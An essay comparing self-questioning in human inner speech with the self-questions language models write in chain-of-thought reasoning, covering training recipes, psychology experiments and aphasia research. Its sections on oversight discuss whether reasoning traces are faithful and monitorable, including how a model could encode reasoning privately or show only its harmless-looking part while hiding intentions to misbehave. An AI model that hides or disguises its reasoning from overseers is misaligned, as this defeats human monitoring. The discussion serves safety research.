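# Self-Questioning in Language Model Reasoning and in Human Inner Speech

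## Inner speech, written model reasoning and the question that joins them

Inner speech is silent speech that people address to themselves. Private speech is also addressed to oneself but said aloud, and it is common in young children. In both, people sometimes ask themselves questions and then try to answer them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also write questions and then answer them in the reasoning that many of them produce before a reply. Psychologists have spent decades studying what talking to oneself does for people. What self-questioning does for a model is a newer question, and it matters in practice because the companies that build these models would like to learn from the written reasoning how a model arrived at an answer or an action.

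### Talking to oneself

Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, define inner speech as the experience of language without audible articulation, and warn that this covers very different experiences. Fernyhough and Borghi, in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, add that the speech is directed to the self. This matters for self-questioning, where one person supplies both the question and the answer. Brinthaupt and Morin (2023), in *Self-talk*, and much of sport psychology use the broader term "self-talk" for both silent and spoken forms, so it may be unclear from a finding about self-talk whether anyone spoke aloud. Inner speech can be expanded, in full sentences, or condensed into fragments that only the thinker could follow.

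The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children's talk to themselves develops into adult inner speech. His *Thinking and Speaking* describes an experiment in which the experimenters arranged for children getting ready to draw to find the paper or the right pencil missing. One child said, "Where's the pencil? I need a blue pencil." The child then decided to draw with the red one and wet it so that it would look blue. The child had used a self-question to identify what was missing, then made a plan without help.

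Adults do much of their talking to themselves silently, partly to remember things. Working memory is the small store of information that a person keeps available during a task. In an influential model, the sound of a word fades from this store within a second or two unless the person rehearses it. Someone adding 38 and 27 in their head gets 15 from the units and may repeat "carry one" until they reach the tens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) reports an argument that inner speech in such cases is part of the reasoning, because the person has to return to the words and interpret them before continuing.

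### Why a model's writing feeds its next step

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as a loop:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the user's input, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". The model reads the whole sequence so far, computes one new token and appends it to the sequence. It then runs again on the longer version. Only the sequence passes from one run to the next, except for some intermediate results that working systems store to save time, all of which the model could recompute from the tokens.

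Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard, where every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would soon start writing down partial results, because you would forget anything you left off the board.

A single run of the model passes through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last, which limits how much it can compute. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the Transformer, the design under nearly all leading models, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through a written token. A calculation with enough consecutive steps therefore has to go through the text at some point. One example, used by Levy and colleagues, is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems in which each term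 is a sum of products of earlier terms. A procedure that adds one term per run writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, and then gets the next term as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. If the 14 is erased, the next run has to work it out again before it can go on.

The text a model writes on the way to an answer is its chain of thought, or CoT. It serves as the model's working memory in the sense that each token becomes part of the input for every later one. A self-question such as "Is 14 right?" therefore changes the input, but only an experiment can show whether it changes the answer.

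### Reasoning on request and reasoning by training

A prompt can elicit a chain of thought from a model with no special training for it. The user shows the model a few worked examples, or adds a line such as "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out intermediate steps. Developers train reasoning models, by contrast, to write a long chain of thought before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Reasoning models became mainstream during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

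The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first version, R1-Zero, the reward had two parts: one for a correct final answer, and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags. What the reasoning contained earned nothing. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training scored every attempt against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

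Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are correct and that all 16 have the right format. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A question such as "is that correct?" inside a correct attempt gets the same credit as the rest of the attempt, whether or not it helped. Over thousands of problems, habits that raise the success rate should become more common, but a harmless phrase that does nothing could survive too. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, saw self-questions emerge in a small model rewarded only for accuracy and format.

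In practice, prompting and training overlap. R1-Zero's template instructed the assistant to think before answering. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the template for a more recent reasoning model, Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning. That template calls for an "inner monologue" and compares it to working on scratch paper. To prepare the finished R1, DeepSeek also trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. So developers are partly responsible when a trace reads like somebody thinking aloud.

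The origin of a chain of thought also affects how far an overseer should trust it. Korbak and colleagues observe that prompted reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else a model writes. A reasoning model's trace is under much less of that pressure if training rewards only the result, so it may contain things that training would have penalised in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. This applies only partly to R1, because DeepSeek graded its reasoning together with the final response for harmlessness.

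### Four kinds of self-question

Self-questioning means asking oneself a question in words and then answering it. These questions serve different purposes. For example, someone with a tax return due may ask "Will I do it tonight?" before they start. This is a *motivating question*. Its answer is a decision, which more information about tax would not provide. Psychologists who study this form call it interrogative self-talk and contrast it with the statement "I will".

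"What do I need to know first?" is a *decomposing question*. It breaks the job into parts, and its answer (such as last year's return or the bank's interest statement) is used in a later step. A prompting method called self-ask makes models write such questions.

A person filling in a form may stop at an instruction to copy a figure across and wonder, "Why does this step follow?" This is a *comprehension question*, which calls for an explanation. The person could have copied the figure without an explanation and got the same total.

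The *checking question*, "Is this right?", comes at the end. It concerns work already done, and if the answer is no, some of that work has to be redone. In a model, this question is part of reflection, text in which the model examines or revises what it has already written. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives a typical example from a reasoning trace: "Wait, hold on, is that correct?"

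Researchers often count different kinds of self-questioning together. *Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) uses a scheme from child psychology that puts all questions and answers to oneself in one category, with "where does this go… here" as its example. Kim and colleagues likewise mark any trace that contains a question followed by its answer. Such counts measure how much questioning occurs, but a benefit found for one kind of question is not evidence that another kind helps. For instance, evidence that checking catches errors would not show that a motivating question such as "Will I do it?" is useful to a model, and it is far from obvious how it could be, since the model will produce an answer anyway.

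A model can also check its reasoning without asking a question, so question marks can be a misleading sign of self-checking. R1-Zero's best-known self-correction begins "Wait, wait. Wait.", and the trace then returns to the original equation and starts over. To test the effect of self-questioning itself, an experiment needs to compare questions with statements that have the same content.

### The argument, and what would test it

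People who compare a model's reasoning to an inner voice and hope to oversee the model by reading that reasoning rely on an argument they seldom spell out. The version below is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author.

1. Self-questioning in words helps people direct their thinking.
2. A model's written reasoning does for the model what inner speech does for people.
3. So a model's self-questions help to produce its answer.
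4. Plain-language text that helps to produce an answer shows an overseer how the answer came about.

If all four premises hold, an overseer who reads a model's self-questions can see how it reached its answer. But premise 3 doesn't strictly follow from the earlier premises, because a chain of thought could do everything that inner speech does even if the questions in it had no effect, just as a useful conversation can contain idle remarks.

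Premise 1 is about people, whose inner speech nobody else can observe. One approach is to block it. Some participants work on a task while repeating words aloud, such as the days of the week, and others do the same task while tapping out a pattern, which also divides attention but doesn't block inner speech. If the first group does worse, inner speech was helping with the task. To test questions in particular, experimenters have to assign some people to ask themselves questions and others to make statements, but Brinthaupt and Morin caution that phrases supplied by a researcher may be unlike anything the participants would say to themselves. Fernyhough and Borghi add that some studies instruct people to use inner speech but never measure what they produce. Questionnaires, and devices that beep at random moments to prompt a report, are better for measuring how often people talk to themselves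 than whether it helps.

Premise 2 needs evidence from both people and models. Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with building blocks, and sorted its 509 utterances into the categories used for children. This kind of comparison measures how similar the content is, but talk with similar content can serve different purposes. Evidence about function, which is harder to get, would compare what people lose when they cannot talk to themselves with what a model loses when it has to answer without writing anything. The design of the models also matters. Levy and colleagues point out that scratch paper supplements a person's memory, while a model's tokens are the only thing that lasts from one step to the next.

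Experimenters can also test premise 3 directly by deleting, rewording or inserting a self-question, letting the model continue, and checking whether its answer changes. If the answer changes reliably, premise 3 could hold even if the comparison with people failed. Experimenters need to control for length, because every extra token slightly increases the computation available to a Transformer, whatever the token is. If a model does better with self-questions, they should therefore compare it with the same model writing an equal amount of other text.

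Premise 4 involves two properties that must be kept separate when interpreting later evidence. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs. To test faithfulness, researchers might plant a hint in the prompt, confirm that it influenced the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. To test monitorability, they might give the reasoning to a monitor, usually another model, and measure how much misbehaviour it detects.

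Many such tests do not test the premise, which concerns text that *helped*. If a model could have answered without writing anything, its written reasoning may have played no part in the answer, and finding that reasoning uninformative would not count against premise 4. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) addresses this by ranking cases by how necessary the chain of thought was and intervening at three of those levels in four models. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) takes a more abstract approach. It considers how much the chain of thought Z reveals about the output O to someone who already has the prompt X, written I(Z;O|X). If this quantity is zero, reading the chain adds nothing to reading the prompt, but even if it is above zero, a real monitor may be unable to decode the information.

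Levy and colleagues think the reasoning behind premise 4 is mistaken in principle. Their Catalan procedure needs the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but the list does not show how the procedure computed them. A variant could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, which would work just as well for the procedure but mislead anyone else who read them. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in theory use words in such a private way. They expect that current models mostly don't, because training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do, though further training might erode it. They also accept that a chain of thought may contain only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning while the rest stays inside the model, so their position is considerably weaker than premise 4.

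## What inner speech does in human self-control

### From conversation to inner speech

In Vygotsky's account, inner speech develops from conversations with other people, and the questions adults silently ask themselves come from questions others once asked them. A parent helping a child with a jigsaw might ask, "Where does the blue piece go?", which directs the child's search. Later, working alone, the child may ask the question aloud and then answer it. This is private speech, which Vygotsky saw as the stage at which children start to do for themselves what an adult used to do for them. Eventually the speech becomes silent, but it should keep the form of a dialogue because the child has taken over both sides of the exchange.

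John B. Watson, a founder of behaviourism, thought that children's talk to themselves simply gets quieter until it becomes a whisper and then silent thought. Vygotsky objected that the language changes too. As Alderson-Day and Fernyhough explain, the grammar is shortened, as in notes, because thinkers already know what they are thinking about. Words also gain private associations. For example, "interview" normally refers to an appointment, but in someone's inner speech it may also include the worry about it and the need to prepare.

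These changes end in condensed inner speech, which retains little of the sound of speech and in which points of view that would take turns in a conversation are present together. Fernyhough proposes that people use this form by default and expand it into fuller dialogue under stress or when a task is hard. If so, a fully worded "Wait, did I already add the salt?" would suggest that something has become difficult.

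In the 1920s, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described children's self-directed talk, which he called egocentric speech. He considered it a sign of immaturity and expected it to give way to proper communication as children's social skills grew.

If private speech is just poor communication, children have no particular reason to do more of it when a puzzle gets harder. If they use it for guidance, as Vygotsky thought, they should talk more on hard tasks, and the talk should go with better performance. Children do talk to themselves more when a task is difficult or no adult is helping, and Alderson-Day and Fernyhough judge the evidence on difficulty and performance largely favourable to Vygotsky. Private speech can also persist into adulthood, which counts against the idea that it is a childish stage.

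In one experiment, children solved the Tower of London, a planning puzzle in which they moved rings between poles to match a target arrangement. Children who talked themselves through it aloud more also tended to be worse at remembering words that sounded alike than words that didn't. That difference appears when people store words by their sound, so these children probably used inner speech as well.

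This is still a correlation, and counting what children say is a crude way to measure what they do with words. A silent child may be using inner speech all the time, and some private speech is pretend play or language practice that has little to do with self-control. Another objection is that children may be able to hold the sounds of words in mind from as early as 18 months, before private speech appears. If so, that ability can't have come from internalising private speech. But Vygotsky was trying to explain how children come to direct themselves with language, and they could still learn to do that if they already had the memory for it.

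### Blocking the inner voice

Experimenters have blocked inner speech by having people repeat words aloud while alternately adding to and subtracting from a series of numbers. In the hard version of this switching task, nothing on the screen shows which operation comes next, so participants have to keep track. In earlier experiments summarised by Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), repeating words made people worse at this version, but the impairment disappeared when a plus or minus sign, or a colour, marked the operation.

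Participants had probably been reminding themselves which operation came next, and no longer needed to once the screen showed it. If repeating words simply made sums harder, a plus sign wouldn't help, because the arithmetic is the same in both versions.

In Nedergaard and Lupyan's own version of the task, in which nobody had to repeat anything, keeping track of which operation came next made people somewhat slower and less accurate. The 93 adults added 3 to each number or subtracted 3 from it, in blocks of 30 numbers. When they only had to add, they took 2.30 seconds per problem and got 98.1% right. When they had to alternate without a cue, they took 2.69 seconds and got 93.9% right. Accuracy rose to 97.2% when a plus or minus sign showed them which operation to use.

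Alderson-Day, Mitrenga and colleagues (2018) note in *The varieties of inner speech questionnaire* that studies using the same method have also linked inner speech to planning, holding back a response and mental flexibility. Inner speech may also help people persist. According to BBC Science Focus' *What your life would be like without an inner voice*, Nedergaard showed in 2023 that it improves performance on physically demanding or boring tasks. Persisting at a dull task is closer to what most people mean by self-control than alternating sums is.

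A blocking experiment shows that people were using inner speech, but not that they needed it. Blocking it may slow them down even if they can do the task without it. The method also doesn't reveal what the participants were saying to themselves. Someone keeping track of the sums could be asking "Which one now?" or just telling themselves "subtract", and repeating the days of the week would disrupt both.

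### Asking people, and interrupting them

The easiest way to study inner speech is to ask people about it. Alderson-Day, Mitrenga and colleagues tested 35 statements on 1,472 people, many of whom had found the survey through a newspaper's books and science pages. They then tested a shortened list of 26 on 377 students. People rated how often each statement applied to them, from "never" to "all the time". One statement describes self-questioning almost exactly: "going back and forward asking myself questions and then answering them". Ratings of this statement correlated closely with ratings of others about having a conversation with oneself.

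About 47% of the students' responses to the items on dialogue were "often" or more frequent, compared with about 20% for the items on condensed inner speech. This fits poorly with Fernyhough's suggestion that the condensed form is the default, though people could easily fail to notice speech that has lost most of its sound and grammar.

Racy and Morin (2024), in *Relationships between Self-Talk, Inner Speech, Mind Wandering, Mindfulness, Self-Concept Clarity, and Self-Regulation*, gave questionnaires to 227 students and found only weak correlations between self-talk and self-regulation, from −0.16 to 0.21 depending on the kind of self-talk. The highest accounts for only about 4% of the differences in self-regulation between students. Mindfulness correlated more strongly with self-regulation, at 0.43. Racy and Morin suspect that self-criticism does little for self-regulation. People who struggle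 to control themselves may also talk to themselves more because they need to, which would hide any benefit of self-talk for self-control.

A more basic problem with questionnaires is that people may not know how often they talk to themselves. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt instead has people note what was in their mind just before each of a series of random beeps, then go through it later in a detailed interview. Estimates from sampling methods vary widely. Some older studies found inner speech in more than half of samples, a later one found it in 26%, and *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* gives an average of 20%.

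*Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) compared the two methods in the same people. Fifty-one students filled in an earlier version of the questionnaire, and then a phone app alerted them twice a day for two weeks to rate what had been going on in their heads. They answered 63% of the alerts on average. The two methods agreed reasonably well on condensed speech (a correlation of 0.69) and less well on hearing other people's voices (0.46). The correlation for dialogue was 0.30, which was not significant at the study's threshold.

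For evaluating and motivating oneself, the correlation between what students reported on the questionnaire and what they reported when interrupted was 0.03, which is essentially zero. Their average score also fell from 19.5 out of 24 on the questionnaire to 12.1 when they were interrupted. This scale covered telling oneself to do things and judging what one has done, so the measures disagree most on the part of inner speech that matters most for self-control.

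The app was not necessarily right. It used a single statement for each scale, and the one chosen here covered evaluation but not motivation. Two alerts a day could also easily miss the few seconds in which somebody talks themselves out of a third drink. If inner speech helps self-control at rare moments, its average frequency is a poor measure of its importance.

In about 22% of samples in Hurlburt's interviews, people reported a definite thought without words or images. One participant was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, and experienced the whole question at once without any words. So people can apparently wonder about something without asking themselves in words, at least as far as they can tell.

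### People who report little or no inner speech

Some people say they have no inner voice. If they are right and still run their lives normally, inner speech can't be essential to self-control. Nedergaard and Lupyan looked for such people among 1,037 who had already filled in a questionnaire. They recruited 46 adults with low scores for inner speech and 47 with high scores. The two groups were similar in age and education, and both did four tasks.

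In the memory task, participants saw five words one after another and typed them in order. In the rhyming task, they saw two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and judged whether the names rhymed. The third was the adding and subtracting task. In the last task, they had to judge quickly whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People are usually slower to tell apart two different cats than a cat and a dog. If silently naming the animals causes this delay, people with less inner speech should show less of it.

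| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in order, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words recalled in order, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes recognised, similar spelling | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes recognised, different spelling | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Alternating sums without a cue, correct | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Alternating sums without a cue, time per problem | 2.68 s | 2.71 s |
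| Silhouettes judged correctly | 95.6% | 95.5% |

Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people with less inner speech remembered fewer words and made more mistakes when judging rhymes. They were no slower at judging rhymes once the researchers adjusted for other differences. They did about as well as everyone else on the sums, even without a cue, the condition in which blocking inner speech had impaired performance in earlier experiments. Both groups showed the same delay with the silhouettes.

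On the memory and rhyming tasks, the disadvantage disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud. For these tasks, using speech seems to matter more than whether it is silent or aloud.

The sums are the best evidence that other methods can replace inner speech in self-control, but the study could have missed a small disadvantage. With groups of this size, it had an 80% chance of finding a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The low scorers might also use silent words without noticing them, in which case their success at switching wouldn't show that words are dispensable. Nedergaard and Lupyan say that their measurements can't settle this, but the low scorers' trouble with rhymes suggests that the groups differ in more than how they describe themselves.

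Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name anendophasia for a lack of inner speech. A published commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the group differences as an original contribution but calls it unfounded to conclude that some people have no inner speech at all. That criticism looks right, since many people in the low group reported having some. The experiment compares people who have less inner speech with people who have more, and even a little may be enough to remember whether to add or subtract.

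### Is language a medium of thought?

In Plato's *Sophist*, a speaker describes thinking as a conversation of the soul with itself. A rival view is that thought is wordless and inner speech only puts it into words afterwards.

Philosophers who give inner speech a larger role can start from Vygotsky. In conversation, children learn to ask for reasons and raise objections. Later they can do the same silently. If someone silently objects to their own plan and then changes it, it would be odd to deny that this is thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many philosophers who hold that producing inner speech is literally speaking, only without sound. If so, a person can ask a question in inner speech just as they can aloud.

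Words may improve the reasoning as well as being part of it. The sentence "If I take the early train, I'll miss the call" states how two events are related, so you can ask whether it is true. Some philosophers, including Peter Carruthers, have gone further and suggested that language combines information that would otherwise stay in separate parts of the mind.

One difficulty with this view is that something has to produce the sentence, and if that is already a complete thought, the words again seem to come after the thinking is done. Defenders can reply that an image, a feeling or an earlier remark to oneself may be enough to start a sentence, and that the thought becomes definite as the words come. But nobody has fully explained how this would work.

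*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) draws on evidence from people who have lost language. A stroke can leave someone with severe aphasia, unable to use or understand most words and grammar. Some people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, carry out plans and work out what somebody else believes. For example, people with aphasia who are shown 123 followed by 321 can see that 654 should follow 456 (The New York Times, 2024).

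Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers first locate a person's language areas by finding the regions that respond more to language than to a similar-looking task without it. When the person then does arithmetic, logic puzzles or demanding memory tasks, those areas stay largely quiet and other areas are active. Some neuroscientists dispute the method, arguing that language processing is spread much more widely across the brain. If they are right, low activity in these areas is weaker evidence for the conclusion.

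If people don't need language for thinking, its main use is presumably communication, and Fedorenko and colleagues argue that languages have the features you would expect of a good code. They include ambiguity among these features because listeners can usually work out the meaning from context, which lets speakers reuse short, easy words. The linguist Noam Chomsky has instead treated ambiguity as a sign that language is not primarily for communication, since ambiguous messages are hard to understand. Fedorenko and colleagues respond that ambiguity would be hard to explain in a language made for private thought, because our thoughts don't seem ambiguous to us.

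The evidence from aphasia is mixed. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a sorting rule and then drop it when it changes without warning. People with worse comprehension did worse on the test. Those who could repeat words fairly well but had trouble understanding them also reasoned badly, so losing the ability to rehearse can't be the whole explanation.

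Fedorenko and colleagues expect some results like this, because the brain areas for language and for reasoning lie close together and one stroke can damage both. The two kinds of evidence should not be weighed equally in deciding whether language is necessary for reasoning, because a few people who reason well without language are enough to show that it isn't, however the average patient performs.

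The same cases can't rule out that words help people who have them. It is also unclear how many people with aphasia have lost their inner voice. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, a small pilot study, most participants reported frequent inner speech. One who reported less described seeing words as if on a teleprompter. Researchers therefore need to test for inner speech before assuming a patient manages without it, though this matters less for the severe cases that Fedorenko and colleagues rely on.

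Evidence from childhood bears more directly on Vygotsky's theory. Some deaf children with hearing parents spend years with little or no language, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. The delays could mean that talking to oneself helps reasoning develop, but they could equally arise because the children missed what other people would have told them.

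Other replies are about what language is for. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. *Why language really is not a communication system* argues on evolutionary grounds that language first served some other purpose and that humans later used it to communicate. Fedorenko and colleagues make no strong claim about the origins of language, and neither reply explains how a person with severe aphasia can do algebra.

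The scans and the blocking experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Fedorenko and colleagues separate the language areas, which handle meaning and grammar, from a nearby area that plans the movements of speech. Repeating "Monday, Tuesday" keeps speech planning busy. Silently rehearsing "subtract" may also depend mostly on speech planning and use little grammar. If so, inner speech could help people stay on task while the language areas remain fairly quiet. Fedorenko and colleagues also leave open whether language makes some thinking faster or more accurate, and call the evidence complex and controversial.

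### A tool with substitutes

Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point out that memory researchers mostly ask what inner speech is necessary for, while Vygotsky's followers study it as a tool that people may or may not use. The evidence on self-control fits the tool view. Inner speech seems to help most when people have to remind themselves what to do next. When the task provides the reminder, such as a plus sign telling them to add, blocking inner speech does no noticeable harm.

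A reminder doesn't have to be verbal, either. In a University of Copenhagen (2024) article, Nedergaard mentions participants who tapped with the index finger for one type of task and the middle finger for the other. The taps served the same purpose as saying "add" and "subtract". Together with the cases of people who plan and reason despite severe aphasia, this makes it very unlikely that self-control in general requires inner speech. The premise that talking to oneself helps people direct their thinking still holds, but only in the sense that it often helps.

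It is harder to say how far these substitutes can replace inner speech. Two fingers are enough to stand for two operations, but they would be less useful for a plan with ten steps, and it is hard to see how a finger could stand for a question like "Why didn't that work?"

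## What asking oneself questions does for people

Asking oneself a question may help because it requires a search for an answer, whereas a reminder such as "subtract" already gives the next step. Psychologists have tested this most directly with the motivating question, by comparing people who ask themselves "Will I?" with people who tell themselves "I will". Researchers have studied comprehension questions much more, because teachers want to know whether students learn more when they stop to ask why something is so.

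### "Will I?" and "I will"

Senay, Albarracín and Noguchi (2010), in *Motivating Goal-Directed Behavior Through Introspective Self-Talk*, gave 53 psychology students a minute to prepare for some anagrams. Some students spent the minute thinking about whether they would work on the anagrams, and the rest spent it thinking that they would. They all then had ten minutes to rearrange the letters of ten words to make new ones, such as "sauce" from "cause". Students who had thought about whether they would do it solved 2.60 anagrams on average, against 1.84 for the others, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

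Senay and colleagues think that a question leaves people free to answer no, so people look for their own reasons to say yes. They expect people who find such reasons to form a stronger intention and then act on it. Acting for one's own reasons, rather than from guilt or pressure from others, is called intrinsic motivation. Similarly, in conversation, "Can you pass the salt?" respects the other person's freedom more than "Pass the salt" does. Therapists often use open questions so that clients come up with their own thoughts about reaching a goal.

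In the other three experiments, students thought they were doing a handwriting task. In one, 50 students wrote "Will I", "I will", "I" or "Will" 20 times before working on the anagrams. Those who wrote "Will I" solved more than the other groups, by about one standard deviation, and the other groups did not differ detectably from each other. In another, 46 students wrote "Will I" or "I will" and then listed the exercise they planned for the following week. Those who wrote "Will I" planned more hours of exercise, but only among students who had just written out numbers in a pattern (2, 4, 16, 64). Students who had written random numbers showed no such difference. Senay and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that random numbers would make people less likely to read the two words as a meaningful sequence.

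The last experiment, with 56 students, tested whether the phrase works through intrinsic motivation. Students who wrote "Will I" rated their intention to exercise at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for those who wrote "I will". They also agreed more with intrinsic reasons for exercising, such as wanting to take responsibility for their health, but no more with reasons such as guilt. When Senay and colleagues controlled for intrinsic motivation, the link between the phrase and the intention nearly disappeared, as expected if the phrase works through motivation. But the students rated their intentions before their reasons, so stating a strong intention may have led them to endorse admirable reasons for it, which would produce much the same statistics.

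There are other reasons for caution. Only students in the first experiment considered a question, since copying out "Will I" 20 times is not the same as asking oneself something. The overall tests in the four experiments gave p-values of .04, .035, .048 and .048, all just under the usual .05 threshold for significance. Some of the more specific comparisons were clearer, but one of them is hard to believe. Among students who had written patterned numbers, the reported difference in planned exercise was about three standard deviations, much larger than the average difference in height between men and women.

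### Attempts to repeat the result

In *When Interrogative Self-talk Improves Task Performance*, Puchalska-Wasyl (2014) tried the handwriting version on Polish students. They copied either "Will I do" or "I will do" for two minutes, then had seven minutes to solve 14 anagrams. In the first experiment, with 65 students, those who copied the question solved an average of 5.42 anagrams and those who copied the statement solved 5.22, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, with 120 students, the averages were 5.70 and 5.60. If the true effect were 0.6 standard deviations, an experiment of that size would detect it about nine times out of ten.

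The language may be part of the problem, because Polish has no good equivalent of a bare "Will I", and Puchalska-Wasyl suggests that adding "do" could have made the phrase feel more like an order. That doesn't explain the results of Van Raalte, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *I will use declarative self-talk . . . or will I?*, who used the exact phrases "Will I?" and "I will". In five of their six studies, they found no significant differences between the question, statement and control groups. In the remaining study, which involved a physical task, both self-talk groups performed better and were more motivated than the control group, but the question worked no better than the statement. When they pooled all six studies, they found no significant differences between the conditions.

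Other research suggests that self-talk helps in sport. In *Self-Talk and Sports Performance*, Hatzigeorgiadis, Zourbanos and colleagues (2011) pooled 32 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, with larger gains on new tasks and on tasks needing fine movements. Puchalska-Wasyl points out that phrases supplied by researchers worked about as well in these studies as phrases people chose themselves (0.49 against 0.44). This partly answers Brinthaupt and Morin's worry about supplied phrases, and it means that artificial wording alone probably doesn't explain why "Will I?" failed to beat "I will".

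Puchalska-Wasyl also considered that "Will I do it?" might motivate only people who answer yes. In a third experiment, 251 students copied "Will I do it? Yes, I will", "Will I do it? No, I won't" or "I will do it". They then rated how far the phrase had imposed a way of thinking about themselves. Puchalska-Wasyl analysed only students with extreme ratings and removed outliers, which together excluded 103 people.

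The benefit of the question with "yes" appeared among the 43 students who felt a strong influence from the phrase, although it should have appeared among those who felt none. Of these 43, the 17 who copied the question with "yes" solved 6.71 anagrams on average, against 4.35 for the 17 who copied the statement. Those who copied "No, I won't" solved 4.78, but there were only nine of them, and the difference between "yes" and "no" was not significant.

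Nobody predicted this benefit, and it appeared only in a small subgroup, so it justifies little more than another experiment. Puchalska-Wasyl offers another explanation for it. Students who copied "Will I do it? Yes, I will" may have learned to say "I will do it" whenever they had doubts. If so, the statement helped them, and the question was only a cue to say it.

There is better evidence that questions affect what people choose. In *The modulating role of self-posed questions in repeated choice* (Lohmann, Jones and Albarracín, 2019), 121 students learned which dessert was behind each of several doors, picked their favourites and practised choosing them repeatedly. They could then choose freely, but sometimes a phrase appeared before a choice, which was a question for some students and a statement for others.

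| Phrase before the choice | Students repeating their practised choice |
|---|---|
| No phrase (students who otherwise saw questions) | 41% |
| "Which one should I choose?" | 61% |
| "Which one should I not choose?" | 25% |
| No phrase (students who otherwise saw statements) | 43% |
| "Choose this one:" | 51% |
| "Don't choose this one:" | 36% |

The questions changed people's choices more than the statements did. Lohmann and colleagues think that the practised dessert is the first answer to come to mind, so the positive question makes people more likely to choose it again. But the statements may have been less effective because they made less sense. "Choose this one:" is strange to read when it doesn't point to any door, and people responded more slowly after it than after no phrase.

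The students also had instructions to use the phrases in deciding. In an earlier experiment, Lohmann and colleagues told people that the questions were only there to focus their eyes, and the positive question raised repeated choices from 47% to just 52%. Choosing the same dessert again isn't an achievement either, so these results don't rescue the claim that "Will I?" makes people perform better. (Albarracín is an author of both papers.)

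### Explaining a text to oneself

People can use the answer to a comprehension question later. For example, someone who works out why a rule holds may be able to apply it to a case that isn't in the textbook. Educational psychologists usually study this as self-explanation, in which learners explain new material to themselves as they study it.

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) builds on an earlier study of eight college students learning physics from worked examples. The four who later did best on test problems, with 82% correct, had given an average of 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the other four, who got 46% correct. But able students might explain more because they already understand more, so the next step was to have people explain and see whether they learned more.

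The 1994 experiment used a 101-sentence passage on the circulation of the blood. Fourteen pupils, aged about 13 or 14, explained each sentence after reading it. At 22 points the experimenter also asked what a part of the system, such as a chamber of the heart, was for. Ten other pupils read the passage twice without prompts.

One pupil read that the septum divides the heart in two and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs while the left side pumps it to the rest of the body. The pupil concluded that the septum is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", which the passage hadn't stated. Chi and colleagues counted only such additions as self-explanations, not paraphrases or remarks about whether the pupil was following.

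The pupils who explained improved by 32 percentage points and the others by 22, measured by tests before and after the reading. On the harder questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points, respectively. One of these questions was why the pulmonary vein, which carries blood from the lungs to the heart, has no valve. To answer it, pupils had to combine facts from the passage with common sense about pressure and distance.

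These pupils may not have been questioning *themselves*, since an adult supplied the questions. *Self-Explaining 2*, from the education website Seneca Learning, lists the experiment's prompts, which include "How does it relate to what you've already read?" and "Does it raise a question in your mind?" But Chi and colleagues report that pupils often kept explaining without further prompting after the first few sentences, which resembles the move in Vygotsky's theory from another person's questions to one's own.

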